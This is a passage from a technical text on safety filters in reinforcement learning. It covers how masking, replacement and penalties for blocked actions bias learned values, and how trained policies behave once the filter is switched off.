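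Their larger test used a simulated motorway on which the agent could stay in its lane or move left or right. The reward depended on how close the car's speed was to its desired speed. The filter blocked unsafe lane changes, enforced a keep-right rule and, for comfort, allowed at most two lane changes in ten seconds. All agents trained on the same 500,000 transitions from random driving, and the results are averages over ten training runs.

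The agent with restricted targets was the only one that obeyed all the rules at every step, and it also drove fast. The agent whose filter restricted only its choices performed worst and never changed lanes.

That result supports the restricted target, but it is more extreme than the counterexample would suggest. The comfort rule may have contributed, because the filter applies it by predicting how many lane changes the agent will make under its learned policy. A policy learned without restrictions might change lanes so often that the filter blocks every change but still allows driving straight. If so, the filter's predictions contributed to the failure along with inflated action values.

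Kalweit and colleagues also trained their agent on about 20,000 transitions from recordings of human drivers on German motorways. In simulated traffic with 20 to 40 vehicles, it performed as well as the agent trained in simulation, but it did worse with 50 or more. The drivers had never used the filter. An agent using the restricted target can still learn from such data because the algorithm applies the filter to the stored next states.

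*Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) had already used a restricted maximum for a different purpose. Its agent played the text game *Zork*, which accepts more than a thousand commands, most of them useless at any moment. A second neural network learned from the game's error messages which commands to eliminate, and the agent ignored those commands both when it acted and when it computed targets.

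They assume that an optimal policy never includes an invalid command. The restricted and unrestricted maxima would therefore be equal if the values were exact, and the restriction mainly saves time and reduces estimation errors. In the courier problem, the blocked action is the most rewarding, so the restriction also changes the final plan.

Elimination saved a lot of time in the harder tasks. In one quest with 215 commands, the agent with elimination clearly outperformed an ordinary deep Q-network and roughly matched an agent with a hand-picked list of 35 commands. In an easier quest, the elimination agent and the ordinary network both did well in two of three settings, and elimination sped up learning considerably in the third. These experiments restrict both the choice of action and the update target, so we can't tell from them how much each restriction contributed.

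### What the filter must provide

To restrict a target, the algorithm has to know which actions the filter allows in the next state. This can require many more checks than acting does. With three actions and 32 stored transitions per update, the filter may have to make 96 checks each time.

The agent could store the list of allowed actions with each transition, but the list becomes outdated if the filter changes. Kalweit and colleagues instead recalculate the list for every batch. A filter that acts after the agent may have no list to store, because it normally checks only the proposed action. With continuous actions, the algorithm has to search the allowed region for the highest value.

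The stored state must contain everything the filter uses. For the hot water tank, the water level is not enough, because whether the valve may close depends on how long it has been open. RECREG handles such rules by adding a record of the relevant history to the state.

The target is too low if the filter wrongly excludes the best allowed action, and it can still be inflated if the filter lets through an action that it will later block. Zahavy and colleagues eliminate a command only when they have strong statistical evidence against it. This protects useful commands but leaves many invalid ones in the maximum early in training.

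### What the restricted target leaves untrained

The restriction stops the value of "jump" from affecting other entries, but it does not correct that value. The uncorrected value has no effect while a mask blocks "jump". If the filter instead replaces actions after the agent proposes them, the agent still prefers to propose "jump" in E.

Training the blocked action's value requires another update. Besides using the crediting rules or RECREG's zero, a designer can change the training loss. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) adds a term to the deep Q-learning loss that lets the agent learn from forbidden actions. This agent ran into the constraints less often during training and reached near-optimal behaviour sooner than an ordinary deep Q-network.

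### When there is no list of allowed actions

Sometimes the designer has a controller that behaves safely but no filter that can judge every action. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, use the probabilities with which such a controller chooses its actions. Their target is

r + γλ ln Σ_a′ π̃(a′|s′) exp( Q(s′,a′)/λ )

Here π̃ is the controller's policy, mixed with a little random choice so that no action has probability zero. The parameter λ sets how strongly the target favours the controller's usual actions. The target approaches the ordinary maximum when λ is very small, and uses the average value under the controller's policy when λ is very large. Lim and colleagues prove that this operator also has a unique fixed point.

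In the courier problem, the choice of λ can change the robot's route. Suppose π̃ gives "walk" a probability of 0.95 and "jump" 0.05, while their values are 2 and 10. At λ = 1, the target for "edge" is about 6.3, so the robot still prefers it to the road. At λ = 5, the target falls to about 2.6 and the robot takes the road. The drawback of a large λ is that it also keeps the agent close to the controller when a different safe action would earn more reward.

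Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 cells in which the agent must avoid holes. The method learned faster and more consistently than standard Q-learning on the same safe data. They report that standard Q-learning overestimated values near the holes. But the entries for unsafe actions stayed at zero in both tables, and FrozenLake normally gives a positive reward only at the goal, so untried actions probably did not inflate the targets in this test.

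Their experiments with CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, are more relevant because they use neural networks. In four of six settings, the estimated values closely matched the returns the agent later received, while several competing methods gave estimates that were much too high or too low. In the other two, the method had to learn the controller's policy from data and did so poorly, so its value estimates were inaccurate and its performance was limited.

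### Correcting values by simulation

Another approach leaves the original table unchanged and recalculates values shortly before the agent acts. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* does this for an agent that trained without a filter and must then act with one in a changed environment. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also trains on transitions simulated with a model of the environment.

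Before each step, the filter checks whether the agent's preferred plan is safe for the next action and the N after it. If it is, the agent carries on. If not, the program copies the values for the nearby states and simulates many steps from those states. Whenever a simulated action is unsafe, the filter replaces it, and the program updates the copy with the result. The agent then uses the copy to choose its real action, and the filter checks that action again before execution.

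When the courier robot is in S, a check with N = 0 covers only the move to the edge. That move is safe, so the program corrects nothing and the robot takes the worse route. With N = 1, the check also covers the jump, so the program simulates jumps that turn into walks and moves the copied value of "jump" from 10 toward 2. With a step size of 0.1, twelve such simulations bring it below 4.44, the point at which the route through E stops looking better than the road. The copied value of "edge" falls too, because the program also simulates that move.

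The copied values converge to the filtered optimum if the model is complete, the environment does not change, the horizon covers every reachable state, and the learning settings are suitable. Short horizons cannot guarantee convergence, but they can be enough in practice.

In one grid world, new obstacles blocked the route that the agent had learned. The agent got stuck with a filter that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", and also with the predictive filter at N = 0. With the predictive filter at N = 1, the agent reached the goal in 6% more steps than the shortest path, averaged over several starting positions. At N = 2 the excess fell to 5%, but the computing time per step rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

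A second grid world shows why the corrections go into a copy of the action values. A gate on the shortest path stayed closed until the third time step. An agent that retrained in this environment learned a 13-step detour. The predictive filter started along the same detour but detected that the gate had opened. Because the original values were intact, it could return to the original route, and it arrived four steps earlier than the retrained agent. The simple filter did even better here, but only because stopping at the gate happened to be the right response.

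Moving obstacles are harder to handle because the simulation has to allow for every place they might go. An obstacle that moves one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells by the third predicted step. That is more than half the cells in each grid used in these experiments, so a filter with hard guarantees would have few safe routes left to compare.

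## What does the policy do when the filter is switched off?

If the filter is disconnected after training, every proposed action reaches the environment. In state E, the courier robot then walks or jumps, depending on the action values it learned in training. The table shows the case where the robot takes the action with the highest value, the filter always replaced "jump" with "walk" during training, every value the rule updates has converged, and the penalty is 1.

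| Update rule | Q(E,jump) | Q(E,walk) | Choice in E without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposal | 2 | 2 | a tie, so chance decides |
| Credit the proposal, with a penalty | 1 | 2 | walk |
| Credit only the executed action | initial value | 2 | jump if the initial value is above 2 |
| Credit both, with a penalty for the proposal | 1 | 2 | walk |
| Move the blocked action toward 0 (RECREG) | 0 | 2 | walk |

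The third row is harder to predict with a neural network, because successful jumps over ditches can also raise the value of "jump" at the ravine.

These values matter only if the robot reaches E. If the algorithm credits proposals, the robot prefers the road in S and takes it even without the filter, so the tie has no effect unless a closed road or a random action brings the robot to the ravine. An agent that credits only executed actions and gives "jump" an initial value of 10 is more dangerous. It goes to the ravine and jumps if its target is unrestricted. If the target is restricted to allowed actions, the agent takes the road but would still jump if it reached E.

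The table also applies only if learning has stopped. If the robot continues to learn without the filter, a single exploratory jump that it survives brings a reward of 10. With a step size of one half, this raises an entry for jumping from 1 to 5.5, and the robot then prefers jumping to walking. The penalty for blocked proposals therefore protects a frozen policy but not one that still explores, unless the reward accounts for the damage.

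### Why a mask leaves blocked actions untrained

With a mask, the agent never proposes "jump", so the action value for "jump" keeps its initial value, as in the third row of the table. A mask affects the policy's scores similarly in a policy-gradient method.

Huang and Ontañón show this with an example of four actions whose scores all start at 1. Before the program converts the scores into probabilities, the mask replaces the blocked action's score with a huge negative number, such as −100 million. The blocked action's probability is then practically zero, and each allowed action's is one third. If the policy draws the first action, the gradient is 0.67 for that action's score, −0.33 for each of the other two allowed actions' scores, and 0 for the blocked action's score.

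The mask replaces the blocked action's score with a large negative constant, so changing the original score has no effect on the masked probabilities and its gradient is zero. The original score is therefore still 1 at the end of training, and the policy uses it again as soon as someone removes the mask.

Without the mask, how often the policy picks the blocked action depends on how far training has moved the other scores. The gradients of the three allowed actions sum to zero, so their scores still total 3. If training moves them to 3, 0 and 0, the blocked action has a probability of 11%. If they reach 7, −2 and −2, the probability falls to about 0.2%. In a state that the agent rarely visited, the scores have hardly moved, so the probability is still close to 25%.

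An untrained action value can be worse, because it may start above all the others. Scores that start out equal give some protection. The average of the allowed actions' scores stays the same, so the highest of them never falls below the blocked action's score. A neural network weakens this protection, because updates in other states can change the blocked action's score.

Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask from their trained harvesting agents. With the mask, the agents earned a reward of 40 on all four map sizes. Without it, they earned 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next, and about 17 on the two largest. They also selected an invalid unit 64 times per episode on the smallest map and at least 150 times on the two largest, in episodes of at most 200 steps.

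The number of blocked options probably explains much of this trend. To select a unit, the agent chooses among 16 locations on the smallest map and 576 on the largest, and usually only two of them are valid. If the best location has a score of 7 and each of the 574 blocked locations still has a score of 1, the blocked ones have a combined probability of 59%, even though each one is unlikely.

Huang and Ontañón conclude that the agents still behave usefully to some extent without the mask. That is reasonable for a game in which an invalid command only wastes a turn. If each invalid command could destroy a robot, the same policy would be useless without its mask.

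### Tests with the filter removed

A filter that corrects proposed actions gives the policy more information than a mask does, but the policy may still be unsafe without the filter. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. Its filter uses a control barrier function, which in this task measures the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter blocks any velocity that would reduce this distance too quickly and executes the closest allowed velocity instead.

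They trained four variants with PPO: one with the filter, one with an extra reward term that penalises unsafe proposals, one with both, and one with neither. Each trained for 1,500 steps in 4,096 parallel environments. The table shows how often each variant then reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term ("dual") | 99.0% | 92.7% |
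| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither ("nominal") | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the dual and filter-only agents are almost impossible to tell apart. Without it, the filter-only agent fails in most environments and does worse than the agent that trained with no protection. A likely reason is that the task reward penalizes collisions. The unprotected agent crashed during training and received this penalty, but the filter kept the filter-only agent from crashing.

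When the filter is switched off, most of the dual agent's safety comes from the reward term. The dual agent succeeded in only eight more environments out of a thousand than the agent with only the reward term, a difference that could easily be chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's motion, the gap grew to about four percentage points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter also prevented violations during training and made learning faster. The success rates are reported without their spread across training runs, so the smaller differences should be treated with caution.

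Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger comparison in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 configurations, and tested the finished policies with and without the filter. In one task, the agent balanced a pendulum. In the others, it docked a spacecraft in two or three dimensions while obeying a speed limit that became stricter near the target.

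In experiments, agents sometimes became dependent on the filter, though agents trained with the same settings can differ in how dependent they become. In two-dimensional docking, PPO agents whose updates credited the proposed action without a penalty succeeded in 92% of runs with the filter and 34% without it. This filter simulates its backup controller to decide whether an action is safe. When agents were trained with a penalty, success still fell from 73% to 46% when the filter was switched off. With a different filter, which uses a set of safe states defined in advance, penalised agents docked in 88% of runs with the filter and 89% without it. Without the filter, these agents broke a safety limit on only about one step per episode.

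The agents that credited their proposals kept the pendulum upright without the filter, even when they trained without a penalty. In this task, the reward already favours an upright pendulum, so the filter and the reward discourage the same actions. The same would be true for the courier robot if its reward included the expected damage from jumping.

When PPO credited only the executed action, the filter kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps but intervened 28 times per episode. Without the filter, the pendulum left the safe range after 65 steps on average. Agents trained under the same rule with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, lasted all 200 steps with or without the filter. The PPO result may therefore come more from the on-policy mismatch described earlier than from any leftover value for blocked actions.

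A policy can also come to rely on the filter to perform the task. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO agents to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight, with a penalty that grew with the size of the filter's correction. The return measured only how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum of 250.

| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
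|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At the two lower penalty weights, the policy could barely follow the path without the filter, which suggests that it had come to depend on the filter's corrections. At the two higher weights, the average return hardly changed when the filter was off. But every policy violated constraints without the filter, including those trained with the highest penalty.

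*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported a less favourable result for penalties in a version of *Snake* with an opposing snake. Some filters gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action. All the agents performed similarly in the final test with a filter. In the test without one, the agent that had trained unprotected did better than every agent that had trained with a filter. The paper suggests that the penalty may have fallen on actions that could lead to a violation later, rather than on those that cause one immediately.

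### How to measure the bias

The easiest measure to collect is the intervention rate during training, because it only requires counting the steps on which the filter changes an action. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, this rate was lowest when the update penalized the proposed action. With masking, the filter never has to correct a proposal, so they instead report the size of the allowed set during an episode relative to its size at the system's resting point. This figure is not directly comparable to the intervention rate.

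A low intervention rate may mean only that the agent did not visit risky states. A courier robot that always takes the road has a rate of zero, even if it would jump on half of its visits to E. The rate can also fall during training because the agent explores less.

In the spacecraft results, the intervention rate predicts unfiltered safety poorly. In three-dimensional docking, penalised soft actor-critic agents triggered fewer than two interventions per episode with one of the filters, but broke a safety limit on about 36 steps per episode without it. This gap need not mean that the agents had come to depend on the filter, because agents trained without any filter, and with a penalty for actual violations, showed nearly the same pattern. They had 0.6 interventions per episode with the filter and 30 violations without it. One correction may prevent many violations, because a spacecraft that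 exceeds its speed limit can stay above it for many steps.

When a filter intervenes early, the number of interventions can also overstate how often the policy would break a limit without it. In two-dimensional docking, one filter made small corrections near the edge of the safe region. It intervened 135 times per episode on PPO agents trained with a penalty for violations but no filter. With the filter off, these agents broke a limit on only about one step per episode.

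A second measure is the share of unsafe proposals in each state. The tester chooses a set of states, computes the policy's action in each, and runs the filter's check without executing anything. For a masked policy, the tester uses the scores before masking. If the courier robot breaks ties at random, the result is 0% in S and 50% in E, so this measure reveals the problem even if the robot never goes to E.

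This measure depends on which states are chosen. Logs from filtered runs are a convenient source, but *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), which studies robot policies under safety filters, notes that interventions change which states the robot visits. The logs may therefore leave out states the robot would reach without the filter. The measure also repeats the filter's mistakes, since it counts a harmless action as unsafe if the filter would block it.

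It misses plans that reach a blocked action through allowed ones. For example, going to the edge in order to jump counts as a safe proposal in S. To find this fault, the tester can compare the value the agent predicts with the return it collects under the filter. The courier robot with an inflated target predicts 9 but collects 1.8. Other estimation errors can produce the same kind of gap, so the tester still has to check whether blocked actions caused it.

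The most direct test is to run the policy without the filter in a simulator. This also shows what happens after the first unsafe action, when the policy may be in a state it never saw in training. A run may never reach a risky state on its own, so some runs should start in one. Detecting rare failures takes many runs. After 1,000 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. The result depends on how accurately the simulator models the real system.

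A test without the filter has to count safety violations as well as successes, because a policy can complete its task without the filter and still depend on it for safety. In two-dimensional docking with the predefined safe set, PPO agents trained without a penalty docked in 85% of runs with the filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke a safety limit on an average of 155 steps in episodes that lasted about 230.

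### When the bias matters

A preference for blocked actions causes damage only when one of them gets past the filter. Suppose the filter misses one in every 1,000 proposals it should block, and the courier robot visits E 10,000 times. If the robot always proposes "jump", it will jump about ten times. If it proposes "jump" on 1% of its visits, it will jump 0.1 times on average. This calculation assumes that the filter and the policy fail independently, but an unfamiliar state could cause both to fail at once.

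Designers sometimes remove the filter on purpose. Yang and colleagues did so because noisy position estimates and limited computing power make a filter difficult to run on a humanoid robot. Their dual-trained policy steered a Unitree G1 robot around obstacles without a filter, even when commands directed the robot toward them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) recommends that designers who plan to remove a filter do so gradually. The program applies the filter with a probability that falls over time, so the agent experiences the consequences of actions the filter would have blocked while it still has some protection. This is an option only where those consequences are acceptable, for example in a simulator.

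A filter can also become weaker while it is in use. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) build a filter that masks each state-action pair on a list of the agent's past mistakes. To save memory, they suggest deleting entries that agents rarely encounter, reasoning that a better policy will not repeat many early mistakes. This is risky because once a pair is masked, the agent gets no further gradient against that action in that state. If the state comes up again after the deletion, the policy may repeat the mistake.

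Other failures come from conditions that the filter was not built for. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) notes that a filter keeps acting outside its design conditions, but its guarantees no longer hold. Its corrections can even reduce safety. In a task that required transporting deformable objects, *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) found that the policy alone kept 57.8% of runs safe. A fixed filter, trained in advance, reduced this to 18.2%, while a filter that adapted during operation raised it to 80.2%. An operator who discovers such a mismatch may have good reason to switch the filter off, after which safety depends on the policy alone.

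### Policies that are meant to keep their filter

Many designers never intend to run the policy without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume the filter stays on after training, and say that the policy's dependence on it is then not a problem. On this view, the policy and the filter are one controller, so we learn little about the controller's safety by testing the policy alone.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) goes further and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. The filter corrects the policy during training, and the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. The agents in *Learning When to Act* (2026) benefit from the filter's protection. They choose both what to do and how long to wait before the next control step, and with the filter they needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode than agents without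 it. Requiring the policy to be safe without the filter could rule out such long waits. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports keeping the filter with a proof that, under its assumptions, training and deploying with the same filter need not reduce the best performance the agent can eventually reach.

This argument is good when the deployed filter matches the one used in training and the system stays within the conditions the filter covers. It is weaker when an operator might disable the filter or move the policy to another machine. Training can provide some protection against those cases with little loss of return. In the drone experiment, a penalty weight of 10 gave an average return of 211 with or without the filter, about 2% below the best filtered result. The penalty preserved much of the drone's ability to fly the path without the filter, but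 unfiltered returns varied widely and the policy still broke its constraints, so the penalty did not replace the filter's safety guarantee.

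## Should blocked proposals be penalised?

A penalty subtracts a number p from the reward each time the filter blocks a proposal, and the agent credits the reduced reward to the proposed action. When the agent stores its values in a table, any positive p breaks the ties that let it keep proposing blocked actions and leaves the best filtered policy unchanged. The size of p matters once the agent explores constantly, uses a neural network, or faces a filter it cannot predict.

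### The effect in a table of values

Without a penalty, a blocked action has the average value of its replacements, Q̄(s), which is never above the best allowed value. With the penalty, the value of a blocked action a becomes

Q(s,a) = Q̄(s) − p ≤ max_{b ∈ A(s)} Q(s,b) − p

The blocked action therefore ends up at least p below the best allowed one.

A state is worth as much as its best action, and the best action is never a blocked one, so

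V(s) = max_{all a} Q(s,a) = max_{a ∈ A(s)} Q(s,a)

An allowed action is worth its expected reward plus γ times the value of the next state, and p appears in neither term. The values of allowed actions therefore satisfy the same equation as under the restricted target, and its only solution is the same for every positive p. For the courier robot, only the value of "jump", 2 − p, depends on the penalty. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* adds that this filtered optimum is also the best safe policy, provided the filter is permissive enough.

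The size of p does affect how long the robot keeps preferring a blocked action. Suppose the value of "jump" starts at 10, the value of "walk" has already reached 2, and the step size is one half. "Jump" falls below "walk" after seven blocked proposals with p = 0.1, four with p = 1, and one with p = 10.

A blocked action can still rank above a poor allowed one. Suppose E also has the footbridge, worth 3, and the filter always replaces "jump" with it. If the penalty p is 0.5, "jump" is worth 2.5, which is less than the footbridge but more than walking. An agent that submits a ranking of several actions would put "jump" second.

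All of this concerns the values that learning eventually reaches, so it does not rule out results like those in Alshiekh and colleagues' larger grid world, where the penalised agents settled on worse routes.

### Replacements the agent cannot choose

The argument assumes that the agent could have proposed the replacement action itself. This may not be true if the filter has its own fallback controller. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, for example, the controller could pick a motor command that was not in the agent's list of discrete actions.

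Suppose the filter at the ravine blocks the jump and instead lowers the robot on a winch, for a reward of 5, and the robot has no winch action of its own. With a penalty of p = 1, proposing "jump" is worth 4 and walking is worth 2, so the robot learns to propose the jump to get the winch. Only a penalty above 3 stops this.

Some filters reject the action and leave the agent where it is. If every allowed action has a negative value, the agent can then do best by proposing blocked actions forever. A penalty of p per step adds up to a discounted total of p/(1 − γ), or 10p when γ is 0.9. If the best allowed action is worth −2, p must exceed 0.2 at that discount factor to make that action the better choice.

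### Exploration next to a blocked action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* notes that a penalty changes the goal of the optimisation. This doesn't affect an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, since it never incurs the penalty. But an agent that keeps exploring incurs it regularly, and an on-policy method includes those penalties in its action values.

Suppose the road is in poor condition and gives only 1.5, so the route through E, worth 1.8, is better. The robot learns with Sarsa and picks at random between its two actions on 20% of its steps. It therefore proposes "jump" on a tenth of its visits to E, and a penalty of p makes E worth 2 − 0.1p on average. The value of "edge" is then 0.9 × (2 − 0.1p). At p = 1 this is 1.71, and the robot still goes to the edge. At p = 5 it is 1.35, and the robot takes the road. The robot's preference switches to the road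 at a penalty of about 3.3.

Like the fall in the cliff-walking example, the penalty lowers the values that an on-policy method learns near the ravine, but it does not affect Q-learning's values. PPO is affected because its policy is random during training and its value estimates describe that policy. The distortion shrinks as exploration declines. Some designers may want it, because a filter can fail and distance from the ravine is then valuable, but a penalty chosen to break ties is not an estimate of that value.

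### Networks spread the penalty

A penalty for jumping at the ravine can also lower the value of jumping a shallow ditch if a neural network estimates the values, but not if they are stored in a table.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analyse this for policy-gradient methods without a mask. They consider an action a that is invalid in every state the agent has visited so far but valid in a state s* that it has yet to reach. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for all n actions, then after T training steps

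π_T(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

Here K_T is the accumulated suppression. Each step increases it by an amount that grows with the learning rate, how often the policy still picks action a, how far a falls below the policy's average return, and how similar the network's features for s* are to those of the visited states. The proof assumes that invalid actions are worse than the best valid one by some margin and that the policy's scores are linear in the features.

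Suppose the courier robot has four actions and has so far trained only at ravines. At the start, it would jump a ditch 25% of the time. If each training step adds 0.01 to K, the bound after 500 steps is about 0.17%, or one attempt in 600 visits. The robot could correct its mistake by jumping a ditch once or twice, but it now rarely tries.

Training can suppress a blocked action without an explicit penalty, as long as the action's return is below that of the alternatives. A penalty widens the gap and so speeds up the suppression. Many algorithms also give the policy a small bonus for staying random, which keeps the action's probability above a floor. However, the guaranteed floor can be too low to be useful. With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus weight of 0.01, it is e^(−10,000).

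The linear assumption limits the theorem, but Zabounidis and colleagues measured feature correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 in deep networks throughout training. Their experiments in the games Craftax and MiniHack also showed the predicted exponential decline. The decline most affected actions that are rarely valid, such as going down a staircase. These are often the actions the agent needs to finish the task.

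Masking prevents the suppression because blocked actions receive no gradient, but the network then learns nothing about when an action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore add a classifier that shares the policy's lower layers and predicts the mask. Their agent scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 43.9 with the true ones. The classifier teaches the network when an action is valid, as a penalty would, without lowering the action's probability in other states.

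An older result is consistent with this. Huang and Ontañón also trained harvesting agents with a penalty of 1 for each invalid command. On the smallest map, the penalised agent earned nothing, while the masked agent earned 40. Suppression is one possible cause. Another is that the penalties outweighed the reward for harvesting before the agent learned to harvest, because most random commands in this game are invalid.

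### Filters the agent cannot predict

The table argument also needs the filter's decision to depend only on what the agent observes. Suppose the filter allows the jump on calm days and blocks it in strong wind, and the robot has no wind sensor. If half the days are windy, proposing "jump" is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 − p) = 6 − p/2

The best filtered policy is to propose the jump every time and let the filter replace it when necessary. A penalty above 8 brings the value of proposing the jump below 2, and the robot then walks even on calm days. With a smaller penalty, the robot keeps proposing the jump, and the filter intervenes on half of its visits. No penalty size gives both a low intervention rate and the full reward.

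The direct remedy is to give the agent the information the filter uses. *VAM* (2026), a method for training models to play chess, adds the list of permitted moves to the state. A move outside the list ends the attempt with a fixed penalty. Because the move is not replaced with a permitted one, the penalty has to be larger than anything the model could lose by playing a permitted move. An infinite penalty would be equivalent to masking the moves outside the list.

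A human supervisor is harder to describe in a state variable. *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains robot hands with human help, penalises the last few steps before a person takes over. The final step gets the full penalty, and each earlier step gets a fixed fraction of the next step's penalty. With a full penalty of 1 and a fraction of one half, the last three steps lose 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Earlier steps are penalised less because it is less certain that they caused the intervention. The method also penalises only the first few interventions in an episode, so that the penalties do not outweigh the reward for finishing the task. If the person's decisions are partly arbitrary, some of the penalty falls on harmless actions.

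### The benchmark of 2022

For several years, the main experimental evidence for penalties was a benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, which appeared in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. Its two tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor in place while random disturbances pushed it. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. The filter blocked any action that might take the system out of a set of states from which a safe action always exists.

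The experiments used five algorithms: a deep Q-network, PPO with discrete and with continuous actions, and two off-policy actor-critic methods, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC). Each configuration had ten training runs, each lasting 60,000 steps for the pendulum or 200,000 for the quadrotor. The penalty was a constant.

On the quadrotor, crediting the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate, averaged over the five algorithms, for both replacement and projection. The penalised agents also earned more reward than the average for agents trained without a filter. The differences between methods were less clear on the pendulum, which was an easier task.

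The results differ greatly between algorithms, which the averages do not show. The next table gives results for the finished quadrotor policies of four of the five algorithms, with the filter on and replacing each blocked action with a random allowed one. Each cell gives the mean reward (closer to zero is better) and the intervention rate.

| Credited action | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
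|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Proposed, with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Executed | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) | −0.16 (5%) |

The penalty helped continuous PPO. For discrete PPO, the gain of 0.02 is far smaller than the spread between test episodes, and for TD3 and SAC the penalty made little difference. When the update used the executed action instead of the proposed one, both versions of PPO performed very badly, and their proposals needed correction on more than 80% of steps. TD3 did slightly better with this rule than with any other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that the critic learn from the executed action, which is consistent with these results for off-policy methods but not for PPO.

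Under projection, the penalty raised discrete PPO from −0.34 to −0.24 and left continuous PPO about the same (−0.31 without the penalty, −0.33 with it). Crediting the executed action gave −0.44 for both PPO variants but brought small gains for TD3 and SAC.

A third set of runs replaced blocked actions with the output of a failsafe controller. The averaging result predicts ties in this case, because the replacement is always the same and may be a good one. Without a penalty, the filter intervened on 41% of steps for discrete PPO, 27% for continuous PPO and 17% for SAC. With the penalty, the rates fell to 1%, 8% and 4%. Reward improved for discrete PPO and SAC but fell slightly for continuous PPO, from −0.27 to −0.31, even though the filter intervened less often.

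Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a resting point inside the safe region, so it loses little by avoiding blocked proposals. A penalty might do more harm in a task whose best route runs along the edge of what the filter allows. Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need careful tuning, or that the penalty could fail if the agent finds a way to exploit the reward.

Later work found a stronger reason for the penalty in continuous control. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained actor-critic agents that credited the proposed action without a penalty, and 4 of 10 runs stalled. The filter was turning a range of proposals into the same executed action, so the critic gave them all the same value. Such ties do little harm in a table of action values, but here they left the actor with no direction in which to improve.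 A penalty on the filter's corrections removed the stalls. Agents whose critics were trained on executed actions still stalled, which weakens the case for crediting the executed action even among off-policy methods.

### Penalising every blocked action in a state

An agent penalised for blocked proposals learns only about the actions it proposes. The "informed shield" in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* instead gives the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked action in each state it enters, although the agent can choose only from the allowed ones. In the courier problem, one visit to E would lower the value of "jump" even if the robot walked.

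The test used the two-player *Snake* game mentioned earlier, in which each snake tries to eat its own apples first or cut off the other. A deep Q-network trained for 270,000 steps. One set of agents had a reward that favoured apples, and another had one that encouraged attacks, giving 10 for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. The strict filter blocked moves with more than a 1% risk of collision over the next steps, and the permissive one set the limit at 50%.

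For the attacking agents, the table gives wins in 1,000 games after training. All tests with a filter used the strict one.

| Training | Wins without the filter | Wins with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 870 | 913 |
| Strict filter, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict filter, −100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive filter, −100 per blocked action | 741 | 925 |

Training under the strict filter reduced the agent's wins by 172 once the filter was off, and the penalty recovered 78 of them. The agent therefore learned something about safety from the penalty, though less than it did from crashing. The results were similar with the cautious reward. The strict informed filter clearly reduced collisions in unfiltered play, the permissive one did not, and the agents trained without a filter remained the safest.

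The uniform size of the penalty may matter too, not just the delay between a penalised move and a crash. A move with a 2% risk of losing the game has an expected loss of about 2 points, yet under the strict filter it receives the same −100 as a move that is certain to crash. The filter also keeps the agent out of the situations that follow a bad move, so the agent gets no practice at escaping from them, whatever the size of the penalty.

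### A separate loss for forbidden actions

Seurin and colleagues leave the reward alone and change what the network minimises. They study systems that reject a forbidden action, so that the agent stays in the same state and receives a reward of 0. The Q-learning target for such an action is

0 + γ max Q(s,a′)

and it depends on the best action in the very state the agent failed to leave. With γ = 0.99, the forbidden action is worth 99% as much as the best valid one. If the best is worth 0.5, the difference is 0.005, and a network needs many samples to learn such a small gap.

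Their remedy is the frontier loss. For a forbidden action a⁻, it measures the excess

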